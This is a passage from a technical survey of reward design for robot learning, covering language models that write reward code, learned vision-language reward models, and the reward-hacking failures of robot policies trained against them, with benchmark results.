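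Later work applies the same idea to the design process. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people write a separate reward for each environment, then combined them as evidence about one true reward. In studies with grid maps and a seven-jointed arm, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. It also reduced regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward, by 69.8% in new environments. In the grid study, however, participants adjusted sliders to reproduce a path the researchers showed them, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had the computer propose environments that would reveal the most about the true reward. In a simplified driving task, these tended to be cases where the current reward failed,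 and the car's behaviour in new environments improved faster.

In these methods the robot plans with the reward in each new environment, so an error in the reward directly affects what it does there. With a trained policy network, however, a vase penalty has no effect on the policy if no vase appeared in training, and its behavior near a vase depends on how the network extrapolates from the scenes it has seen. To teach the network to avoid vases, the engineer needs both a suitable penalty and training scenes that contain vases.

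### Adding the goal as an input

The basic mug policy is a function of the observation alone, $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. It may have learned to grip and carry in ways that would work equally well for taking the mug to the sink, but it has no input for requesting that. *Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* adds the goal $g$ as an input, so that $a_t = \pi(o_t, g)$.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* trained policies of this kind, relabelling failed attempts so that the policies could learn from sparse rewards. The goal was a position for a box, and the reward depended only on whether the box was close enough to it. This one rule covers every position within the arm's reach, so the engineer doesn't have to write a new reward for each.

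Relabelling works because the goal influences the robot's actions but not the physics, so the recorded motion correctly shows how to move the object to wherever it ended up. The algorithm stores each step with the original goal and again with substitute goals, and recomputes the reward for each. In the experiments, it worked best to use four or eight substitutes for each step, chosen from positions the object reached later in the same attempt. The method requires an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen for a different purpose.

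Policies also learned faster when trained on many goals than on one, even when only one goal mattered. In pick-and-place, they could learn without the advantage of starting with the box already in the gripper if some goals were on the table and others in the air.

The simple shaped rewards tested, which were based on the distance from box to goal, failed on every task. Sometimes the arm learned not to touch the box because a clumsy push would reduce its reward. Training on many goals with a reward only for success worked better, which is evidence against the idea that a policy needs a finely tuned reward.

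These policies were still narrow. For pick-and-place, the goals lay above a 30 cm square on the table, at heights of 10 to 45 cm. A goal contained only a position, so nobody could ask for the box to be upside down. On a real robot, the policy first succeeded in two of five trials because it could not tolerate small errors in the box's estimated position. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all five. The sample is tiny, but the improvement came from changing the training conditions, not the reward.

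### Training on many tasks at once

Kalashnikov and colleagues trained one policy for 12 tasks on seven real robots. Eight tasks were to lift an object from a bin, either any object or a particular one, such as a plastic carrot. The other four were to place or rearrange food on a divided plate. The policy took in a camera image and twelve numbers that identified the task, with one number set to 1 and the rest to 0.

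An attempt at one task could serve as training data for others. If the robot lifted a sausage while trying to lift any object, the success detector could count this as a success at lifting the sausage. The researchers also balanced the data so that common tasks did not crowd out rare ones. They compared the resulting policy with policies trained on fewer tasks, and later added two new tasks involving a cloth.

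| Task | Success with narrower training | Success with broader training |
|---|---|---|
| Lift any object | 82% (two tasks) | 89% (12 tasks) |
| Place an object anywhere on the plate | 63% (two tasks) | 85% (12 tasks) |
| Lift the sausage | 3% (one task) | 39% (12 tasks) |
| Pick up a cloth | 33% (two new tasks only) | 70% (14 tasks) |
| Cover an object with the cloth | 5% (two new tasks only) | 44% (14 tasks) |

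The sausage result is especially informative because both policies learned from the same successful attempts. The broader policy also learned from failures on other tasks, in which the robot often picked up the wrong object. These failures presumably helped it learn to tell a sausage from other objects.

More data did not always help. With balanced data, the average success rate over the 12 tasks was 58% when only similar tasks shared attempts, 55% with no sharing and 35% when all tasks shared everything. The researchers decided by hand which tasks were similar.

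The cloth tasks reached the success rates in the table after less than a day of practice on the seven robots, and further practice raised the rates to 92% and 79%. By comparison, an earlier system, QT-Opt, needed more than 500,000 attempts to learn to grasp objects. Although the policy became quicker to extend, each new task still required a new success detector, a new task code and more training, so users couldn't give it a task that nobody had prepared.

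### Varying the surroundings

Reward-trained policies for walking robots can cope with new places, including real ground that their simulator never reproduced exactly. Typically, the simulator generates slopes, steps and rough ground at random, and the policy takes the desired speed and direction as input. A single engineered reward, mainly for moving as commanded without falling, covers all the terrain. This works partly because most of the reward's terms concern the robot's own body and speed, so they apply in the same way on any staircase.

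Engineers can vary the physics as well as the scenery. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) combined varied physics with hindsight relabelling and a reward given only for success.

Training on random variations of a task makes a policy more robust, but only at that task. For example, training a robot to walk on a thousand random staircases does not teach it to open a door.

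### Why new tasks remain difficult

Meta-World includes a test in which a policy trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then faces five new ones. Algorithms for this test use *meta-learning*, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to an unfamiliar task. In McLean and colleagues' experiments, the policy practiced each new task ten times before the researchers measured its success. It received rewards during this practice, so someone still had to write a reward function for each new task.

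The new rewards had greatly improved results on the training tasks, but on the five new tasks they made no statistically significant difference to MAML, a standard meta-learning algorithm. Another algorithm, RL², did worse with the old rewards, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input and these rewards were so large. Overall success remained modest. Increasing the number of training tasks from 10 to 45 also made almost no difference to MAML. McLean and colleagues suggest that benchmarks need a wider range of tasks, since even 45 may be too few for a policy to learn what different tasks have in common.

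Much of the narrowness therefore comes from the limited range of training conditions and the lack of a task input, not from the reward itself. Behaviour cloning would have the same problem if all its demonstrations showed one mug in one kitchen and the policy had no input for specifying a different task. Engineered rewards contribute mostly because they take so much work to build. If each task needs its own carefully tuned function or thousands of labelled images, engineers will train on only a dozen or a few dozen tasks, and the policy will have little basis for generalising to others.

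## Language models that write the reward code

Much of reward engineering is writing, testing and revising code. Language models write code well, so since 2023 researchers have had them do much of this work, starting from a natural-language description of the task.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems of this kind, states their goal as

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big].$$

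Here $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy produced by training in environment $M$ with reward $R$, and $F$ scores how well that policy does the task. For the mug, $F$ could be the percentage of attempts that end with the mug upright on the shelf. The reward can contain whatever terms help the robot learn, while $F$ is meant to capture what the person wants. In most of these systems, a person must still supply $F$.

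### One round of the loop

In one run from that study, the task was to press a button in Meta-World. A language model received a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, which lists the variables a reward can use. The researchers withheld the benchmark's own reward function. The model wrote eight candidate rewards as short Python programs, with terms named "reach", "press" and "center".

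The system first checked that each program ran and returned sensible numbers, and all eight passed. It then used PPO to train a separate policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never pressed it, so code that runs may still be useless as a reward.

The system kept the best candidate reward and gave the language model a record of how each of its terms had changed during training. The model used this record to revise the reward for the next round. A full search in this study usually had five rounds of eight candidates and trained 40 policies.

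### Acting on the reward at once

An earlier system did not train a policy at all. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 translate an instruction into a reward in two steps. The model first expanded the instruction into a fuller description of the motion by filling in a template. It then wrote code that set the numbers in a reward of the form

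$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Each $r_i$ is an error, such as the difference between the robot's height and a target height $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns the error into a penalty, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. Engineers wrote the error terms in advance, and the language model chose the weights and targets. For the mug, one term could be the distance from the hand to the mug and another the distance from the mug to the shelf.

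A *model-predictive controller* acted on this reward immediately. It used a physics simulator to search for a short sequence of actions with a high total reward, began to carry it out, and planned again from the new state. The user could watch and type corrections. With four instructions, a user got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a method in which the language model wrote programs that called ready-made skills. Without the motion description, a model asked to open a drawer often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but left out one for bringing the hand to the handle.

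Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the preset terms limit what the system can express and that each type of robot needs its own template. Some motions, such as walking gracefully, are also hard to put into words. On a real arm, the system needed an object detector, a three-dimensional box around each object and a printed marker on the table, because the controller needs the objects' positions to plan.

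### Searching for a reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) dropped the templates and preset terms. GPT-4 read the environment's code and wrote the whole reward function, which was then used to train a policy with reinforcement learning. This gave the model much more freedom, but each test was slow because it required training a policy. For each task, Eureka ran five separate searches, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, or 400 candidates in total.

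Its feedback to the language model, called *reward reflection*, lists the value of every reward term and the task score at several points in training. A single final score would not show which term was at fault. These details also matter because a reward that works with one learning algorithm may fail with another, as Booth and colleagues found.

In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. The first reward added the raw distance between the fingertips and the object to the total, so keeping the fingertips farther away would increase the reward. A later version replaced the distance with a closeness score between 0 and 1, made the rotation term more sharply peaked, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

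Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29. Earlier researchers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to work with the human rewards, which favoured those rewards, but Eureka had the advantage of selecting its rewards using the same task score that decided the comparison.

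Eureka also did much better than Language to Rewards on tasks with two robot hands, though not on simple ones such as balancing a pole. Ma and colleagues trained policies on both sets of rewards instead of using the model-predictive controller, so the comparison tested only the rewards. Language to Rewards responds immediately but only within a fixed vocabulary, whereas Eureka can write almost any reward but needs many training runs to find a good one.

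*Text2Reward* (2023) also uses a language model to write reward code from a description of the task. A person can comment on the trained policy, and the model uses the comments to revise the reward. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, its rewards trained policies about as well and as fast as expert-written rewards did, or better.

*DrEureka* (2024) extended Eureka to transfer what a robot learns in simulation to a real robot. Its language model writes the reward and also chooses how widely to vary physical properties, such as friction, during training. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots, summarises the results on a real four-legged robot. When trained with a reward that Eureka had found in simulation, without varied physics or a safety instruction, the robot did not walk at all. DrEureka's best policy walked at 1.83 metres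 per second, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed set-up. DrEureka also trained a robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task with no existing set-up to copy.

### Which parts of the search help

Many variants followed, but their designers tested them with different language models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* therefore introduces a common benchmark, BIRD, which re-implements 14 published methods. The paper compares six of them on up to 21 simulated tasks: simple moving bodies, Meta-World's arm tasks, care tasks such as feeding a patient, and a humanoid that walks or crawls. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all but one of the methods trained the same number of policies.

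The methods performed surprisingly similarly. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines or alters the better ones, was the strongest. It came first on every group of tasks except the humanoid ones, where RDA did better. Most other differences were within the margin of error. CARD trained for about a tenth as many simulation steps as the others and performed worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest.

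The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on or off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- ranking candidates by task success
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- letting it see the last four turns of its work
- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest under its own reward, instead of the last version

Feedback on individual reward terms was among the 26 choices without a clear benefit. This is surprising, because Li and colleagues note that removing reward reflection lowered Eureka's average normalised score by 28.6% on one group of tasks. Newer language models may need less detailed feedback than GPT-4 did, but the study did not test this. It also used only nine tasks, so it could have missed modest effects.

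Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations and found that a combination of simple choices ranked above five of the six published methods, even though it never had access to the benchmark score. A second version, which used the benchmark's own reward to rank candidates, came first overall.

Later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the language model mostly adjusted weights. The researchers also measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's human-written one, ignoring potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same optimal policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World, the generated rewards started at a distance of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which grew slightly over five rounds. Rewards closer to the human-written one did not train better policies, so the search can find a reward that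 works well but differs from it.

### High scores for unnatural behaviour

These findings assume that the benchmark scores measure the right thing. To check, two of the study's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each one completed its task. For most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked.

Nine of 67 humanoid policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward. The robots flailed their way forward, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. The human-written reference reward was at least partly at fault, since two hand-programmed policies earned similar amounts, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place.

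A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The task description presumably did not say to avoid crushing the arm, because a person would take that for granted.

| Tasks | Correlation between human completion ratings and benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 |
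| Simple moving bodies | 0.57 |
| Care tasks | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.26 |

These correlations are rough because there were only two raters, and both knew the purpose of the study. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83). The low correlation for care tasks may partly reflect the difficulty of judging contact from video, which also affects methods that replace the benchmark score with a model's judgement of images. But the simulator measured the 3-kilonewton force directly, so that figure does not depend on the raters' judgement.

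### How generated rewards fail

Most bad candidates fail in more obvious ways. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted failures among the rewards that Eureka and URDP generated for 20 simulated tasks with two robot hands. URDP is a later method that tunes the weights more efficiently.

| Failure | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and success both stay near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |
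| High reward without doing the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

For lifting a pot, a language model added a plausible reward for the pot's upward speed, but the signal was so erratic that the policy learned nothing. For opening scissors, a reward for openness led the hands to hold the scissors slightly open and collect points indefinitely. A success test would expose both failures and let the search discard such rewards, but only after a training run on each.

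Yang and colleagues tried to avoid these wasted runs by learning in advance which reward terms affect success. They trained 4,200 policies with different reward weights on 14 tasks and used the results to build a graph of causes and effects. The language model then gave zero weight to terms with no path to success in the graph. On six new tasks, it wrote rewards without revision, and the average success rate was 85%. When the language model guessed the graph instead, the rate was 9%.

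The preparation took about 50 hours on eight graphics processors. Each round of revision takes about an hour on the same hardware, and Eureka needed four rounds per task, so the graph would make up for its preparation time after roughly 12 tasks. The graph can't help with tasks that depend on quantities it doesn't include, such as the flow of a liquid.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined failures mainly in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so it walked in circles to collect points and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Other rewards were based on misreadings of the environment's code, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

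On the larger version of the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra reward and 58.3% with a reward that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt. With up to three revisions based on the system's diagnoses of failures, success rose to 97.6%. A hand-written reward achieved 100%.

It is less clear that the revisions caused the improvement. In a stricter comparison, the language models received a full description of the environment and a list of common mistakes before their first attempt. Haiku's first rewards achieved 79.2%, and those of two stronger models achieved 91.1% and 99.5%. Revision raised the average in five of six combinations of model and task, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from describing the environment properly at the start.

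Automatic diagnosis can also do harm. The system flagged a reward as hacked if the agent earned a lot of it but rarely succeeded. Simulated running tasks have no success test, so the check produced a false alarm every time, and the language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward.

Even a sound comparison of rewards can mislead if it is made too early in training. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards for a cabinet-opening task at different stages of training. While the policy was still weak, the rankings were unstable or favoured a dense reward that was not the best later. Starting with the dense reward and then switching raised average peak success from 21.5% to 38.9%, although results varied widely between runs. By the end of training, success had fallen to 16.3% with the switch and 2.2% without it. A search that trains each candidate only briefly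 could therefore discard the reward that would have worked best in the end.

### What each new task still costs

Language models make rewards much easier to write, but they don't reduce the training needed to use them. A search that trains 40 policies for a million steps each takes 40 million steps. At 50 commands a second, a real arm would have to move continuously for more than nine days. The search therefore has to run in simulation, and somebody has to build a simulated kitchen with the mug and shelf. Somebody also has to define success and check that the robot doesn't slam the mug down.

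Rewards that are easier to write might make it practical to train one policy on many more tasks than the 12 that Kalashnikov and colleagues used. So far, though, these systems have mostly trained a separate policy for each task. The policy does not receive the task description as an input, so a new request still requires another search and another policy.

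## Reward models that judge a task described in words

Generated reward code still needs the mug's coordinates and has to be generated again for each task. A *reward model* avoids both problems. It is a trained network that takes an instruction and images or video of a robot, and judges how well the robot is doing the task. For another task, the user only has to change the instruction. Bommasani and colleagues suggested a model like this in 2021, and researchers have since built many.

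*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods. Many start from a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The review sorts the methods into five families by the question their output answers.

| Family | Question | Possible output for the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Success |
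| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 60% |
| Relative | Which is better? | The second attempt beats the first |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, and how much is left? | Four seconds to go |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | 60%, not yet a success |

Reward models from different families can give different outputs for the same event and both be correct. If the robot drops the mug where it can easily pick it up again, a progress score should fall, but an estimate of future reward may stay high.

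### Similarity between an image and a sentence

Some of the earliest reward models needed no robot data. VLM-RM (2023) used CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image and a sentence into two vectors, which point in similar directions if the image and sentence belong together. The reward for a state $s$ under an instruction $\ell$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

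$$r(s,\ell) = \frac{f_I(s)\cdot f_T(\ell)}{\lVert f_I(s)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(\ell)\rVert},$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. With this reward, a simulated humanoid learned to kneel from a one-sentence description. RoboCLIP (2023) applied the same idea to a video of a whole attempt, comparing it with a sentence or with a video of a demonstration.

Similarity is a crude measure of success. A mug held just above the shelf looks much like a mug standing on it, and a single image cannot show whether a drawer is opening or closing. The score may also drop when the robot makes a useful move, such as backing away from the mug to get a better grip.

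### Progress learned from demonstrations

A successful demonstration provides progress labels for free, if one assumes that progress is proportional to time. Frame 30 of a 100-frame video then counts as 30% done. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a reward model $R$ on such labels with the loss

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},\ell)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o'_{1:t},\ell)^2.$$

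Here $o_{1:t}$ is the video up to frame $t$, and $o'$ is a video of some other task. The first sum trains the model to output the fraction of the video that has passed. The second trains it to output zero if the video doesn't match the instruction.

A model trained only on successes may give high scores to failures, so Zhang and colleagues made artificial failures by rewinding videos. For example, a ten-frame demonstration might show a gripper lifting a mug. The altered video plays the first six frames forwards and then three backwards, so the robot seems to put the mug down again. The correct scores rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Zhang and colleagues marked only the first frame's position, to keep the model from counting frames.

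The training data included about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's surroundings, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. The robot then practised new tasks described only in words. Its success rates in Meta-World were about twice those of competing methods, and practice improved policies on a real two-armed robot fivefold. Many of the new tasks were similar to the training tasks, such as closing a door after training on opening it.

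During practice, a person still had to say when the robot had succeeded, because the range of scores varied between new tasks and a fixed threshold would not have worked. The robot received the progress score at every step, plus a bonus on success. The bonus has to be large enough to keep the robot from lingering near the goal.

### Grades for whole attempts

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade a complete attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (all requirements met). They chose grades after a simulation experiment in which policies learned much faster from a learned progress reward than from a learned success-or-failure reward. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people can assign them more consistently.

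Robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues made some from successful attempts. They paired videos with new instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short while keeping the original instruction. A vision-language model then checked these examples and discarded doubtful ones. Together with real successes and failures that people had scored, this gave 45,072 training examples.

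On 2,831 test videos whose grades people had checked, the larger model, with eight billion parameters, was off by an average of 0.67 grades. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, by 0.91. Without the manufactured failures, the average error of the smaller, four-billion-parameter model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

Lee and colleagues also used the grades to train a real arm on two tasks, and measured success over 20 trials of each.

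| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The reward model came close to the human on the drawer, where the gap was only two trials, but not on the monkey.

### Comparisons between attempts

Labels based on elapsed time don't work for failed attempts, because a robot can spend time on a task without making progress. But it is easy to rank a failed attempt below a successful one. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to train a four-billion-parameter model on failures as well as successes.

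The model takes eight frames from each of two videos and outputs a number $z$. The predicted probability that the first video shows the task done better is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(z)$ if the first video is better and $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$ if the second is. The model also learns to estimate progress and the probability of success at each frame of the first video. After training, it can score a single video.

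A computer made the comparisons without new human judgements by pairing successes with failures, videos of the right task with videos of another task, and ordinary videos with rewound ones. The data consisted of more than a million recordings of people and of 21 kinds of robot.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested which parts of the training mattered by checking how well the scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar settings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation, was 0.31 when the model learned only from progress labels. It rose to 0.54 with comparisons and 0.64 with failed attempts added.

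On a real robot arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate of π0, an earlier policy from Physical Intelligence, from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. Robometer also determined when the robot had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. With rewards from the smaller RoboReward model, the success rate reached 55%. That model often gave its top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

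Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or how secure a grip is. It would probably miss a problem like the 3-kilonewton push on the simulated patient's arm unless the damage was visible.

### What the scores respond to

Successful videos are a poor test of a progress score, because progress in them rises with time. A common metric measures how closely the scores correlate with elapsed time on such videos. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a score that only reports elapsed time gets a perfect 1.00 on this metric, compared with 0.83 for Robometer and 0.81 for RoboReward.

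Liang, Lin and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of real robot. Annotators marked when each requirement of a task was met and when the robot undid it. Four groups of videos, called *contrast suites*, separate real success from things that usually accompany it.

| Suite | What might happen with the mug | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
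| Action–Effect | The arm goes through the motions with an empty gripper | Score it below an attempt that moves the mug |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The mug ends up neatly on the wrong shelf | Score it below an attempt that uses the right shelf |
| Persistence/Reversal | The arm knocks the mug off after placing it | Lower the score |
| Visibility | The camera's view of the shelf is blocked | Abstain, or report more uncertainty |

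They tested 27 evaluators, of which 19 were specialised reward models and most of the rest were general-purpose VLMs. Many of the final scores were good enough to rank whole attempts. In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, the attempt to which GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete one 85% of the time. The figure was 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model, and would be 44% for a random choice.

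Some evaluators gave failed attempts high scores much more often than others. For 34 failed attempts from the first two suites, Liang, Lin and colleagues counted how often the final score was at least as high as the typical score for a completed attempt. This happened 3% of the time with Flora-Rewarder and 9% with Robometer, but 72% with VLAC-8B, another specialised model.

Scores during an attempt were less reliable. The researchers divided the videos into one-second steps and checked whether each score rose and fell with progress on the task. Of the 17,381 steps in which progress changed, about 10% were setbacks.

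| Evaluator | Complete successes among the 10% of attempts with the highest final scores | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 100% | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 93% | 4% | 21% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| VLAC-8B | 40% | 29% | 12% |
| Random choice | 47% | – | – |

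RoboReward shows the contrast most clearly. Its final grades were excellent at identifying successes, but its score stayed the same on 73% of steps, partly because five grades are too coarse to register small changes. Most specialised models instead reported many false setbacks. On a measure that weights rises and falls equally, a rule that always predicted progress did better than half of the single-camera specialised models.

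Putting something in the wrong place was especially hard to detect, probably because it looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. General-purpose VLMs detected at most 35% of the 54 such setbacks, and no specialised model with a single camera detected more than half. Models sometimes missed even large reversals. In one video, a robot that was putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Scores from five of the nine evaluators shown for this video dropped to near zero, but scores from two ended higher than before.

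Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that scores depend more on how long an attempt has been running than on the state of the task. On 131 attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished, scores from 17 of the 27 evaluators correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the task state in most cases. However, the two correlations typically differed by at most 0.05, so this result alone is weak evidence, and the setbacks that evaluators missed are more convincing.

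No evaluator could indicate that the camera did not show what it needed to judge. On 22 videos that showed nothing relevant, six of the seven VLMs still marked 55% to 99% of the steps as progress when they compared two frames at a time. The instructions for that test allowed only two answers, better or worse. When the same VLMs scored these videos whole, their scores stayed nearly constant. They might therefore detect a useless view if that answer were allowed, but the forced answers would mislead a robot that relied on them.

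### Training a policy against the score

Using a reward model for reinforcement learning is riskier than using it to filter existing attempts, because reinforcement learning changes the policy to produce more of whatever scores highly. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk with a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The study compared training the arm's policy against Robometer, whose weights stayed fixed, with training it against other rewards.

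| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed by opening the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| The simulator's measure of completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would not see that training with Robometer had not worked. Robometer also passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a random success higher than a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was an opened upper drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Such failures were only about a sixth of the total, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

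The explanation starts with a common form of reinforcement learning, which maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy produces an attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

With a strong penalty, a type of attempt becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's rewards averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18.

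If every attempt received the average score for its type and $\beta$ was 0.5, the formula predicts that successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would become less common. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even when the reward model scores them below successes, as long as it scores them above the clumsy failures that make up most of the initial policy's attempts.

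Luo and colleagues tested this explanation on a second task, stacking a red cube while ignoring a decoy. Here the policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. They predicted before training that Robometer would encourage the wrong choice in one of three layouts. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and disappeared in the other two.

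Policies trained in simulation with Robometer's rewards also opened the wrong drawer on a real arm, in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 10% after training on the simulator's measure and 8% before any training.

These results seem to conflict with those of Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, who found that training with Robometer taught a robot to avoid moving the wrong object. The similarity of the objects may explain the difference. Robometer learned to reject wrong tasks by training on pairs of videos with different instructions, which it could often tell apart without working out which of two drawers an instruction meant. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos of the same action applied to another object in the scene.

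They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, the computer returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and scores the new ones, so opening the upper drawer earns no reward. With this change, success on the drawer task rose to 31.3% and wrong-drawer failures stayed at 16.0%, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. The experiments cover only two tasks, though, and resetting objects this way would be harder in a real kitchen.

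Reward models can also fail by giving too little guidance. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose VLMs such as GPT-5 supplied the reward, training failed mainly because the policy raised its score without doing the task. With the paper's own specialised model, the more common problem was a reward too flat or noisy to learn from.

### Rewording the instruction

If two instructions mean the same thing, a reward model should give the same video the same score under both. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 checked paraphrases. The paraphrases changed individual words, changed the grammar, or rephrased the action and its goal. For example, "Put the mug on the shelf" might become "the mug should end up on the shelf".

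When VLMs served as reward models, rewording the task alone could change their judgment from failure to success. Scores became less stable as the wording differed more from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably fixed this. Models trained specifically to judge robots were much more stable. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the problem in ReWiND by training on five to ten extra wordings of each task in their own demonstrations.

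If the wording stays the same throughout training, a phrase that shifts all scores equally may do little harm. Wording matters more when somebody compares recordings that different people have labelled, or uses one threshold for success. Rewriting all the instructions in a standard form would avoid some of the resulting errors.

### Filtering, stopping and shaping

Current reward models are accurate enough for *filtering*, which means choosing good recordings from a larger collection. Filtering requires only a rough ranking of whole attempts, which the best models provide. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to pick clips from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot, then trained a policy on them. Over two tasks, the policy's success rate averaged 4.5 times that of a policy trained on clips chosen by the best alternative method.

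Reward models can also be used to choose between possible actions. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), a video model predicted the result of each of several candidate actions, and a reward model chose one of the actions based on these predictions. This improved success by 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation.

*Stopping* an attempt when the robot has succeeded is harder, because it needs a correct verdict on each attempt. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested VLMs on 2,197 real attempts and found an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would give 0.5. If a detector is right 77% of the time on both, and a robot succeeds in only one attempt in five, as many do early in training, more than half of the detector's "success" verdicts will be wrong.

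Success can be harder to judge when objects are similar. In one of Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, Robometer's usual test for success accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the real successes. Automatic stopping can still save labour where a mistake only wastes some practice, as the results with π0 show, but it is not yet dependable enough to be the only safeguard against a robot doing damage.

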